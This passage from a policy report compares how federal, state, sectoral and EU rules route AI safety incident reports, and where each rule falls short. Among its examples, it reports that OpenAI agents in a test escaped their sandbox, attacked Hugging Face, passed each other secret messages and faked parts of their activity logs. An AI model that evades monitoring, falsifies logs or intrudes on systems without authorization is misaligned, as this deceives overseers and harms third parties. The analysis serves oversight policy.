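The FRONTIER Act would not ensure that developers' reports to Commerce reach anyone who defends computers. It would require the Under Secretary to review each report, but it sets no deadline for the review and does not require anyone to forward the report to CISA, the FBI or the victim. If the bill had been law in August, and the Medicare breach had counted as a loss of control, OpenAI would have had to tell Commerce by about August 15, but Commerce would not have had to pass the warning on.

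The Under Secretary would also have to restrict reports to personnel with a specific need to know. That should reduce leaks, but it also gives a cautious official a reason not to pass a report on. The bill expressly exempts auditors' assessments from the Freedom of Information Act, under which anyone can request federal records, but it has no such clause for incident reports, though existing exemptions might still protect parts of them. These are all drafting faults, and a sentence requiring Commerce to forward cyber incidents to CISA and the FBI immediately would fix the worst of them.

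Funding is a harder problem. The June draft would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI, according to LawAI, a legal research group. The FRONTIER Act authorizes only fees for the new office, to cover the registration of large developers. The commentary *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the bill never mentions CAISI, describes CAISI as sidelined and under-resourced, and says it would be surprising if a new office did better. More money would not solve everything. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's critique of OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework, points out that the blueprint's most important requirements rely on evaluation methods that don't exist yet.

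The office would also be exposed to politics. The Secretary of Commerce would choose the Under Secretary and alone decide whether to suspend a model. An administration close to the industry could ignore warnings, and a hostile one could threaten a company it disliked, although the bill's hearings and court review offer some protection. In January 2025, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major hacks, in the middle of an inquiry into Chinese intrusions at US telephone companies. An office created by statute would be harder to abolish than that board, which was created by executive order, but an administration could still understaff it.

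If the one office fails, whether because of politics or an unread email, nobody else may notice. OpenAI's email sat unread at Services Australia for 35 and a half hours, and no other Australian agency had a copy that might have prompted it to call. The FRONTIER Act would also send reports to a single office, and it would make the Secretary's orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a developer's model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Attorneys general who opted in could also review the reports, but they would get their copies through Commerce, and their main tool is a lawsuit.

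## The case for state and local recipients

While Congress debates the FRONTIER Act, three states have passed laws that require developers to report safety incidents. California's law has applied since January 1, 2026, and those of New York and Illinois take effect on January 1, 2027. Fischer and Presta point out in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) that no federal law clearly requires a company to report that its AI has broken out of a test environment. The simplest argument for state recipients is therefore that states already have reporting laws. State reporting also has bipartisan support, at least in Illinois, where the bill passed 52–5 in the Senate and 110–0 in the House (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

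Emergency response also starts locally. If someone follows a model's instructions and releases a nerve agent in Oakland, the city's firefighters will arrive long before any federal team. The California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) already coordinates local, state and federal help in a disaster. It also oversees a state cybersecurity center, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026).

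Sending reports to several recipients also protects against one that is inattentive or unwilling to act. If three offices each had an independent 10% chance of missing a report, the chance that all three would miss it would be 0.1%. Real failures are less independent, because a badly written report would confuse every office that read it. But willingness to act probably varies more between offices, since voters choose governors and attorneys general separately from the president. After the Hugging Face intrusion, members of Congress demanded key records from OpenAI "to little avail", Mission Local reported, while California's attorney general announced an investigation. He acted on public news, though, so the case is evidence that states will act on what they know, but it provides little evidence about whether reports reach them.

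### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53 is a weaker successor to SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. That bill would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended a reporting system mandatory for developers and voluntary for users. Legislators cited the report in SB 53, which Newsom signed on September 29, 2025.

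The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists the same four kinds of "critical safety incident" as the FRONTIER Act, but it counts unauthorized access to a model's weights and loss of control of a model only if they result in death or bodily injury. The other two kinds, actual harm from a catastrophic risk and a model's deception of its developer, have no such condition. Both texts use the same thresholds for "catastrophic risk." SB 53 excludes risks from information that anyone could find in a similar form from a source other than an AI model of this kind.

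A developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. The report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Developers and members of the public file reports through an online portal, which Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page places under the state cybersecurity center.

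Under SB 53, a developer has only 24 hours to report a critical safety incident that puts anyone in imminent danger of being killed or seriously injured. It must tell an appropriate authority, such as a police force or public safety agency with jurisdiction. The rule applies only to something that is already a critical safety incident. Suppose a developer learns that a customer has used its model to make a poison and plans to release it tomorrow. SB 53 does not require the developer to call the police, because nobody is hurt yet and the model has not deceived anyone. Any responsible company would call anyway, but it is odd that an emergency reporting rule misses this case.

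Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also send Cal OES confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. These are due every three months unless the company informs the office in writing of another "reasonable schedule". Cal OES must restrict reports about internal use to staff with "a specific need to know". The law has no equivalent rule for reports of incidents involving models that customers use.

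Cal OES and the attorney general may each forward an incident report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies", but neither has to. Before forwarding a report, they must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The permitted recipients do not include cities, counties, other states or the companies that an incident puts at risk. Cal OES could presumably still warn a county under its ordinary emergency role without sending the report.

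Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law. Starting in 2027, Cal OES must publish anonymized totals every year.

SB 53 also allows Cal OES to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer that declares its intent to follow the designated standard then complies with the state's incident reporting rules by meeting it. The federal standard need not require reports to California, so the state could stop receiving them.

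SB 53 gives Cal OES no power to order a developer to do anything about an incident. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but only from companies above the revenue threshold. A smaller frontier developer has the same duty to report but faces no civil penalty under the act for ignoring it.

### How New York and Illinois differ

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's law on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The table compares SB 53 with the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which began as SB 315.

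| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the attorney general |
| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining, or having reason to believe, that an incident has occurred | 72 hours after having reason to believe that an incident has occurred |
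| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | Same | Same |
| Trigger | The four kinds of incident described above | Same four | Same four |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records law; need-to-know access for internal-use reports | Exempt, including copies sent to other government bodies; authorized staff only for internal-use reports | Exempt; need-to-know access for internal-use reports |
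| Forwarding | Optional | Optional, but the office must consider telling the attorney general | Optional |
| Equivalent federal report | Can replace the state report | Can replace it, but the state gets a copy at the same time | Can replace it if the federal rules also require equivalent audits |
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; audits from 2028 |

New York's choice of a financial regulator has the advantage that the office can write regulations and charge large developers for its running costs, though it looks like a strange recipient for a warning about weapons or runaway agents. Illinois can also charge large developers, but SB 53 contains no such fee.

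New York and Illinois also require each large developer to give the state three named contacts, so officials will have someone to ask about a report. Neither law requires the state to have someone on duty at all hours to take developers' calls.

### Stolen weights in San Francisco

Suppose that on February 1, 2027, a San Francisco company discovers that an intruder has copied the weights of a model it sells nationwide. All three laws are in force, but none requires the company to tell anyone about the theft, because nobody has died or been injured.

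Two weeks later, on February 15, the company learns that someone used the stolen model to attack a Chicago hospital's computers and that the attack injured a patient. The theft now counts as a critical safety incident in all three states.

| Recipient | Deadline | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| An appropriate authority, such as the FBI or San Francisco police | February 16, if more people are in imminent danger | Investigate the theft; preserve evidence; warn likely targets |
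| New York's office in the Department of Financial Services | February 18 | Warn the banks and insurers its department supervises; inform the attorney general |
| Illinois's emergency agency | February 18 | Alert hospitals and local emergency managers; support Chicago |
| Illinois's attorney general | February 18 | Investigate possible violations of state law; sue the company |
| Cal OES | March 2 | Alert state agencies and counties; forward the report to federal agencies |

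California, where the theft took place, could be the last notified, 29 days after the company discovered it. None of these recipients could disable the stolen copy. The most useful thing they could do is warn other hospitals, and a warning would have helped more on February 1.

The dates also depend on the company finding out about the hospital quickly. It would probably learn of the injury from the police or the news. By then, at least some authorities would know about the attack, although they might not know which model was behind it. The RAISE Act would not apply if the stolen model were unreleased and the company had built and run it entirely outside New York.

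The company could call the FBI or Cal OES voluntarily on the first day, and it probably should. But SB 53's public records exemption covers reports of a "critical safety incident," and a theft that has hurt nobody does not meet the act's definition of one. A cautious lawyer might worry that a voluntary report to Cal OES would be less protected from disclosure than a required one. Other exemptions may well cover it, but legislators could remove the doubt by explicitly protecting voluntary reports.

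An employee might be able to warn the state sooner. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing catastrophic risks if they tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from such a risk. They need reasonable cause to believe the danger exists but don't have to wait for an injury. Illinois also protects reports to its emergency agency. An employee could therefore have a protected right to report a theft that the company has no duty to report, which is an uncomfortable result.

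### What a city, police force or fire service could do

Local agencies can do a lot with a warning about a physical emergency. If a developer reports that a customer has made a poison and intends to release it at a particular train station that evening, police can look for the customer and close the station. Firefighters can bring detectors and protective suits, and nearby hospitals can prepare antidotes. Knowing the substance in advance could also save responders' lives, as it might have in the 2013 fertilizer explosion in West, Texas.

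A useful local warning includes the hazard, the place, the time and a way to respond. Most technical warnings from developers lack at least two of these. If testers find that a new model can help a novice make a nerve agent, a fire chief in Fresno can't check whether the testers are right. The chief could review the department's training and antidote supplies, but that would be just as sensible without the report.

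Sending such a finding to every local agency would also be dangerous. California has roughly 450 emergency dispatch centers, and a message to all of them would put at least that many copies of a sensitive finding in circulation. It would also compete for attention with more than 25 million emergency calls a year. A state office with someone who understands the finding could instead remove the technical details and tell hospitals which symptoms to watch for.

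Cyberattacks fall in between. A police department can do little with the news that an AI agent is exploiting a flaw in widely used software, but the city's IT staff can install a patch. Once an attack disrupts ambulances or the water supply, it becomes a local emergency whatever caused it. Dispatchers could send callers to another hospital, and the water utility could switch to manual controls.

Cities have little power to demand these warnings. SB 53 overrides local rules adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulate how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so San Francisco probably could not order a company to tell the city's fire department about stolen model weights. The Illinois law makes regulating frontier models "an exclusive power and function of the State". These restrictions are reasonable because several sets of local rules would be a nuisance for developers,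 but they make cities dependent on states to forward warnings.

### Staffing and duplicate reports

State offices may not have enough people who can judge a technical claim about a model. Cal OES has 1,914 positions in the governor's budget for 2026–27, but about a third of them handle special programs and grants. The headcount doesn't show how many staff could tell a serious report of model deception from a harmless software fault.

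Cal OES has a discouraging record on a different technical project. It has spent $456.6 million since 2019 on a new emergency call network that it originally expected to finish by 2022 and now expects to finish in 2030. The California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's staff wrote that earlier updates had omitted or understated significant problems. Buying a telephone network takes different skills from reading an AI incident report, so this is weak evidence about how the office will handle its work under SB 53. But it suggests that legislators should check whether the office is ready rather than assume that a big emergency agency can take on any new task.

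The three states could share a team of specialists to assess each report once, and each state could then use its own powers. California and Illinois would have to be careful in sharing reports, because neither state's law lists other states among the bodies to which officials may forward them.

Duplicate reports seem a smaller problem, at least for now. The three laws define a critical safety incident in almost the same words, so a company would have to decide only once whether an event qualifies. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the laws as "substantially harmonized" and as a de facto national compliance standard. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* puts more weight on the differences and calls New York's law "another unique state standard". The deadlines differ, but a developer could meet all of them by filing everywhere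 within 72 hours. The burden would grow if 20 more states wrote their own definitions. The experience of critical infrastructure companies is a better guide to that burden than these three laws, only one of which is in force.

### Whether the 2026 breakouts met the definitions

The most serious weakness of the state laws is their narrow triggers. Fischer and Presta write that no breakout so far has "clearly met that bar". Jonathan Snow, who heads the homeland security division at Cal OES, went further at an Assembly hearing on August 10, saying that the Hugging Face intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

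Three of the four triggers clearly don't fit. Loss of control and theft of weights are reportable only if they cause death or injury, and there is no public evidence that the intrusion did. It also fell far short of the third trigger, a catastrophe with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The same reasoning excludes the Medicare breach. Mission Local reports that SB 53 also did not cover the incidents at Anthropic and Meta, or a May incident in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website.

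The deception trigger is harder to dismiss. According to Mission Local's account of an investigation by the AI evaluation group METR, OpenAI's agents left one another secret messages on a message board and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the board, and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Faking logs looks a lot like using deception to subvert a developer's monitoring.

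KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives one reason this might not count: SB 53 excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the exclusion covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, so the exclusion arguably does not apply.

The remaining condition is that the deception must show "materially increased catastrophic risk". Hundreds of agents carried out a cyberattack without human approval, and SB 53 names unsupervised cyberattacks as one route to catastrophe. But the agents were looking for the answers to a test, and it is hard to see how that could lead to 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Fischer and Presta's use of "clearly" therefore seems right. A cautious company could have reported the intrusion under the deception trigger,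 but a court might not have punished one that didn't.

Snow spoke about two weeks before METR published its findings in late August, and Cal OES does not appear to have changed its position since. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that legislators did not mean SB 53 to cover every cybersecurity problem at an AI company. That describes the law fairly, but the Hugging Face intrusion was not an ordinary cybersecurity incident.

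This weakens the argument from redundancy. Having three offices with the same definition helps if one of them misses a report, but none of them will hear about an event that falls outside the definition. The FRONTIER Act, the federal bill that would override the state laws, has only one recipient, but it is better than those laws on this point because it would require a report of stolen weights before anyone was hurt.

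### The public record so far

No public record shows that Cal OES has received an incident report under SB 53, but the reports are confidential, so it may have received some. The State of California's *Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* page lists Cal OES's first required summary to the legislature as due on January 1, 2027, and showed none filed as of August 2026. New York's first summary is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

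Legislators seem to know almost as little. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". If the first Cal OES summary shows no incidents, readers won't be able to tell whether none occurred in 2026, companies didn't report them, or the definition of an incident was too narrow. Including counts of voluntary reports and reports that fell below the threshold would make the summary much more informative.

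According to KQED, OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had contacted law enforcement and other government authorities about the Hugging Face intrusion. It did not need SB 53 to contact them, and the public can't tell from its statement whether they included Cal OES.

### Who could widen the triggers

The lawmakers behind the three state laws are dissatisfied with the result. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reported that on September 4, Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois jointly asked the leading companies to agree to a safety pact. They called the agents' behavior "a warning shot to us all". Wiener also believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI's leaders opposed that bill but have since called for a stronger SB 53, so an amendment may now meet less resistance from the industry.

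Newsom's office told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated". The law requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, beginning by January 1, 2027, but only to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. Legislators would have to take up the definition of a critical safety incident themselves. The simplest amendment would be to delete the words that limit the triggers for stolen weights and loss of control to cases involving death or bodily injury.

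New York may be able to move faster because the RAISE Act lets the new office consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" if they would help safety and transparency. The office might use that power to require reports of stolen weights or escaped agents before anyone is hurt, though a developer could argue in court that only the legislature can widen a reporting trigger it deliberately wrote narrowly.

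## The case for sector regulators and the owners of exposed systems

A state emergency office or a federal AI office that receives a warning about hospital equipment still has to find someone who understands it. Suppose a developer's testers discover that a new model can take over a common brand of infusion pump, the device that feeds drugs into a patient's vein. A general AI office would probably start by calling the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices in the United States. The FDA already knows who makes the pump and can order a recall. Its staff can also help judge whether hospitals should take the pumps off their networks immediately or leave them alone, since a hasty fix could hurt more patients than the flaw.

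The same argument applies to banks and power grids. A grid operator may be unable to restart a control system to install a patch during a heat wave, and an energy regulator will know that. Sector regulators also already have contacts at the companies they supervise and legal power over them. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) points out that US banks must notify their federal regulator of cyber incidents within 36 hours. A bank's security team should therefore already know whom to call.

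Anthropic found in testing that Claude Mythos Preview could discover hidden software flaws faster than any existing tool or human effort, and decided not to release the model to the public. On April 7, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell privately briefed the heads of five systemically important banks to make sure they knew about the risk and were taking precautions, according to Yale Journal on Regulation's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*. The capability had not yet harmed anyone, so neither the FRONTIER Act nor the three state laws would have required an incident report.

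The meeting came together quickly, partly by luck. Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) reported that many of the executives were already in Washington for an industry event. The meeting left out most of the organizations at risk. RTÉ quoted Anthropic as saying the model could exploit weaknesses in "every major operating system and every major web browser", which small banks and hospitals also depend on. A health regulator could have held a similar meeting that week, but only if somebody had told it about the model.

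### Coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities

In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, O'Brien and colleagues (2024) proposed a system for getting such warnings to every sector that needs them. By "dual-use" they mean capabilities that pose a serious risk to security or public safety but may also help defenders. They borrowed the idea from software security, where people who find a flaw often tell those who can fix it before telling the public. They then refined the proposal through interviews with 66 experts.

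The system has three roles. A finder, usually the developer, identifies the capability. A coordinator, preferably in government, receives the report, judges how serious it is and passes it to defenders, who prepare while the capability is still secret. Defenders include government agencies, AI companies and private firms such as DNA suppliers.

In the cyber example, a developer tests a model partway through training and finds that it has become much better at attacking critical infrastructure without human help. The developer tells the coordinator, which passes the report to CISA. CISA verifies the result, finds it alarming and alerts the National Security Council. Meanwhile, the developer tightens security around the model. The federal agencies responsible for each sector, such as the Energy Department for power, then work with the developer to find flaws in their sectors' systems using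 the model, so that operators can patch them. A year later, a hostile country builds a similar model and attacks, but the attack has little effect.

In the biological example, academic researchers are testing a new version of a biological design tool before its release. They get it to design viruses, and more of its designs look viable than with earlier versions. The tool can also design dangerous proteins that don't resemble known ones. DNA suppliers generally screen orders by comparing them with a list of dangerous sequences, so they could fill an order for DNA that encodes one of these proteins without noticing the danger.

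The researchers tell the company, which tells the coordinator. If the company doesn't report the finding, the researchers can go to the coordinator directly. The coordinator alerts a working group led by the Defense Department or the health department, and the group checks the finding in a military laboratory. Agencies and DNA suppliers then develop screening that doesn't rely only on resemblance to known dangerous sequences, and the agencies may ask the developer to restrict access to the tool. They might have only six to 12 months before many more people could build a similar tool.

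The warning is probably more useful in the cyber example. A patch closes a flaw on every machine that installs it, but new screening takes time to develop, and a determined buyer could look for a supplier that doesn't use it. In both cases, defenders gain time only if attackers don't know about the capability or can't get a model that has it.

O'Brien and colleagues support sector bodies as defenders but not as first recipients. They would centralize reporting because developers who are unsure whom to tell need one clear place to report. Sector agencies, which have the necessary expertise, would handle the response. A developer could still call a contact at the health department directly.

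The coordinator would be cheap by federal standards. O'Brien and colleagues estimated that 15 staff and about $8 million a year would be enough for 100 to 1,000 reports. At the upper end, each employee would handle about 67 reports a year, or slightly more than one a week. That seems manageable if most reports come from a few developers who know what to include, but much less manageable if thousands of independent researchers start sending them.

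### What the US has adopted since 2024

Congress has not created the coordinator. In *An Early Warning System For AI-Powered Threats To National Security*, Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee wanted Congress to give the job and the money to BIS, the Commerce Department's export control bureau.

The nearest equivalent is *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. It directs agencies to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced hacking abilities. A developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The developer and the government would choose those partners together, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The sequence is the same as in the cyber example, except that a developer can decline to take part.

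If large banks are the only partners given early access, smaller banks could become the easier targets. Aspen Digital argues that a public framework should state who is eligible. The executive order does tell CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including advanced models "where appropriate".

The order also created Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws that began work in July. The Treasury runs it with CISA and the Defense Department, and the White House (2026) says it will send prioritized information about threats and fixes to defenders in government and industry. Because Gold Eagle handles particular flaws rather than information about what AI models can do, it could take in the flaws a model like Mythos finds, but its job is not to warn hospitals that such a model exists.

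According to War on the Rocks, channels for sharing cyber information are fairly developed, but biology has no ready-made channels between government and industry. Thirty days would also be far too short to develop new DNA screening. Apollo Research recommends that developers share early signs of a dangerous capability as soon as they identify them. This would give biological defenders more time, but it would also produce more false alarms.

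### Telling the owner first

When a developer knows whose system is in danger, the owner can usually act before any government does. A hospital's IT staff can cancel a stolen password or unplug a server within minutes of a phone call, whereas a regulator told first would still have to call the hospital. In the Medicare case, Services Australia started repairs before most of the central government knew about the problem.

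Most people who look for software flaws already report them first to the company or volunteers who maintain the software, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026). Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security firm Chainguard, told the publication that he expected "some flowchart about who you tell in what order" for every flaw.

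Whom the AI developer tells first should depend on whether an attack has begun. The maker of a program writes the patch, and the hospitals that use the program install it. If nobody is exploiting the flaw, the developer should tell the maker first, because telling thousands of hospitals would spread the secret before they had a patch. If attackers are already using the flaw, the hospitals need to know before a patch is ready. Cybersecurity Dive cites a March estimate by the security firm Mandiant that patches were arriving an average of seven days after attackers had a working exploit. During those seven days, a hospital could still block outside connections to the affected machines.

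A useful notice would tell the owner:

- which product, machine or account is affected, including the version or network address;
- whether someone has already broken in or merely could, and whether the attack is continuing;
- what the intruder did and at what times, so that staff can search their logs;
- what to do immediately, such as cancelling particular passwords;
- what the developer still doesn't know, and how to reach an engineer at any hour.

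The developer should send the notice even if some lines are still blank. "Our test agent logged in to your billing server at 3:10 this morning with this account, and we don't yet know what it copied" is enough for the owner to start work. The owner doesn't need the prompts that made the model attack or the full test results, which would help a thief more than the owner if the notice leaked.

Some owners will struggle to act even on a good notice. *Gold Eagle*, from Katie Moussouris's company Luta Security, warns that most private organizations "still lack critical process basics". A rural hospital with one IT worker may need someone to explain the notice and help with the repair. An owner might also prefer to keep an embarrassing breach quiet, even if patients or customers need to know. Both are good reasons to send the regulator a short copy of the notice at the same time, without making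 the owner wait for the regulator's reply.

Notifying owners directly is harder when the developer doesn't know who they all are. This can happen with flaws in AI models themselves, because many companies build products on the same model and rival models may have similar flaws. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) proposes a Disclosure Coordination Center to route reports of such flaws to the organizations affected.

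### Incidents that fit no sector

A single general-purpose model can endanger both banks and water utilities, and some of its victims have no sector regulator. No US agency supervises Hugging Face, for example, the way bank supervisors oversee banks. Under a purely sector-based system, OpenAI could have warned Hugging Face about the July intrusion but would have had no obvious regulator to tell. O'Brien and colleagues noticed a similar gap for capabilities such as deception and acting without human control, which don't clearly belong to any existing agency. Their coordinator would manage those risks until it found a body better suited to do so.

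The UK planned to rely on its existing regulators, each dealing with AI in its own field. Shaffer Shane, in *AI incident reporting*, a paper for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a UK think tank, concluded that some of them would collect incident reports but would probably miss new kinds of harm from frontier AI. The technology department, DSIT, would lack a clear view of four kinds of incident:

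- failures of highly capable models themselves, such as agents acting against their instructions;
- failures in the government's own use of AI, for example wrongly stopping someone's benefits;
- misuse, such as help with a biological weapon;
- harm from AI companions, tutors and therapists.

This is a judgment about gaps in coverage, not a count of missed reports, but a frontier developer is most likely to need an urgent contact for the first and third kinds. Shaffer Shane recommended that the government start by reporting failures in its own AI systems, which would be relatively easy. DSIT should also ask regulators where the worst gaps are, and build a team to monitor, investigate and respond to incidents.

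Another answer is to make AI a sector of its own. The US government divides critical infrastructure into sectors and gives each a lead agency. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed in August 2026 adding AI to the list, with CISA in charge. That would give developers a natural contact for attacks on their own models and data centers, including weight theft. It would help less when a model carries out the attack, because CISA would still have to alert the agencies responsible for the victims. *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (SC Media, 2026) also predicts bureaucratic difficulties, since the Commerce Department and the Treasury already have large roles in AI policy. CISA's own position is uncertain too, since *White House AI task force faces expertise,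 partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported that the agency was missing from the government's latest AI security project in October.

### Staffing and patterns across sectors

Knowing how a bank works doesn't qualify a regulator to judge a claim about an AI model. Experts told Cybersecurity Dive that the Treasury lacked the expertise to manage Gold Eagle, and Moussouris said the department had neither the mission nor the relationships to coordinate disclosures. She also said CERT/CC, the Carnegie Mellon University team that receives the reports, had too few analysts. Without more money, some reports could wait weeks or months for review, which would cancel out any time a sector expert saved.

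Like the three states, regulators could share a team of specialists, so that each wouldn't need its own AI laboratory. The team would test each model once and tell every regulator, in plain language, which equipment the model can affect and how. The health regulator, for example, would then decide how hospitals should respond.

The hardest problem for separate regulators is spotting a pattern across sectors. Suppose an AI agent tries stolen passwords at a hospital in Ohio on Monday, a bank in Texas on Tuesday and a water utility in Maine on Wednesday, and fails each time. Three regulators might each record a minor incident, and none would know that the same agent had made all three attempts.

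Dixon and Frase, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), propose a federated framework in which one national authority would set minimum requirements for reports, and agencies or other organizations would adapt them to their own fields. Companies would have to report some incidents and could choose to report others, and members of the public could report too. Because the reports would contain comparable information, analysts could pool them and look for trends across sectors.

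Without common rules in health care, US states adopted a shared list of serious medical events in different ways, which made it hard to combine their reports nationally. A follow-up from CSET therefore sets out standard components for every AI report, including the type of incident. According to *Georgetown researchers recommend mandatory AI incident reporting to help manage risks* (Mitchell, 2025), the US had still not adopted mandatory reporting on this model by November 2025, when a newer CSET report again called for it.

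CSET designed its framework mainly to help policymakers learn from incidents, and a database can serve that purpose even if it is months behind. To catch the agent in Maine, one analyst would need both the Ohio and Texas reports by Tuesday night. Sector regulators would have to forward even minor reports within hours, before they knew whether the reports mattered.

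## The case for international recipients

The strongest argument for an international recipient is that a model built in one country can do harm in another, and the developer's home government may be neither harmed itself nor willing to pass on a warning. The analyst trying to catch the agent in Maine has three victims in the same country, but if the agent's next target were a clinic in Nairobi, no US regulator would have the job of warning it.

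The home government may not have the warning, since US law imposes no general duty to report dangerous AI behavior. If it does, it may prefer to keep quiet because the news could embarrass an important American company or be useful to the government itself. US agencies use a formal procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, to decide whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it for spying. If a developer told them that its model had found a way into a router popular in East Africa, they could lawfully decide not to tell anyone in Nairobi.

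An international office could also save developers from finding the right contact in every country. OpenAI chose a public inbox in Australia, which has a well-known national cyber agency, and would presumably have more trouble finding a contact in a country without one. The World Internet Conference lists cross-border exchange of risk information among the most evident gaps in the 24 countries it assessed.

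### What developers must report to the EU

The European Union has done the most to fill this gap. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only the EU and China had adopted mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI by July 2025. The EU AI Act applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. An American developer can therefore be required to report incidents to the EU without having to report them to the US federal government.

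Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. The developer must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, and "as appropriate" to national authorities. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, quotes the deadline as "without undue delay".

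Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that helps control a gas network or sorts job applications. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) explains that providers of these systems report to national market surveillance authorities. If the gas software failed in Poland, its provider would tell the Polish authority, which would have to tell the Commission immediately. If the software ran on an OpenAI model that caused the failure, OpenAI would also have to tell the AI Office under Article 55.

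The act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU law intended to protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The phrase "without undue delay" is vague, so the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives developers fixed deadlines. The Code is voluntary, and Euronews (2026) reported that most leading Western developers signed it but Meta did not.

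| Type of harm | Article 73, high-risk systems | Code of Practice, models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days |
| Breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days, or 2 if widespread | 15 days |

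Under the Code, the time limit for the first report starts when the developer learns that its model was involved in the incident. That report can be short. The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

The five-day deadline matters most for stolen weights. In the San Francisco example, the company discovered the theft on February 1, 2027. If it had signed the Code and also sold the model in Europe, it would have to tell the AI Office by February 6, which is 24 days before its California deadline.

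The Code also covers near misses, which the act never mentions. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, notes that signatories must consider near misses when they identify risks, and must reassess their safety frameworks if near misses suggest that the risks are no longer acceptable. Signatories don't have to report each near miss.

### When the rules apply and what the AI Office can do

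Article 55 has applied to new models since August 2, 2025. Models already on the market by then generally have until August 2, 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The EU has postponed its main rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as elevators. Article 73 will have little practical effect until those rules start.

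The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the office's powers, which are meant to escalate in sequence. The office can demand documents and information, and a developer that sends nothing, or gives an incomplete or misleading answer, risks a fine. The office can also test a model itself. If it finds a serious risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU or withdraw it. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) gives the act's maximum fine as 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, that would be €600 million.

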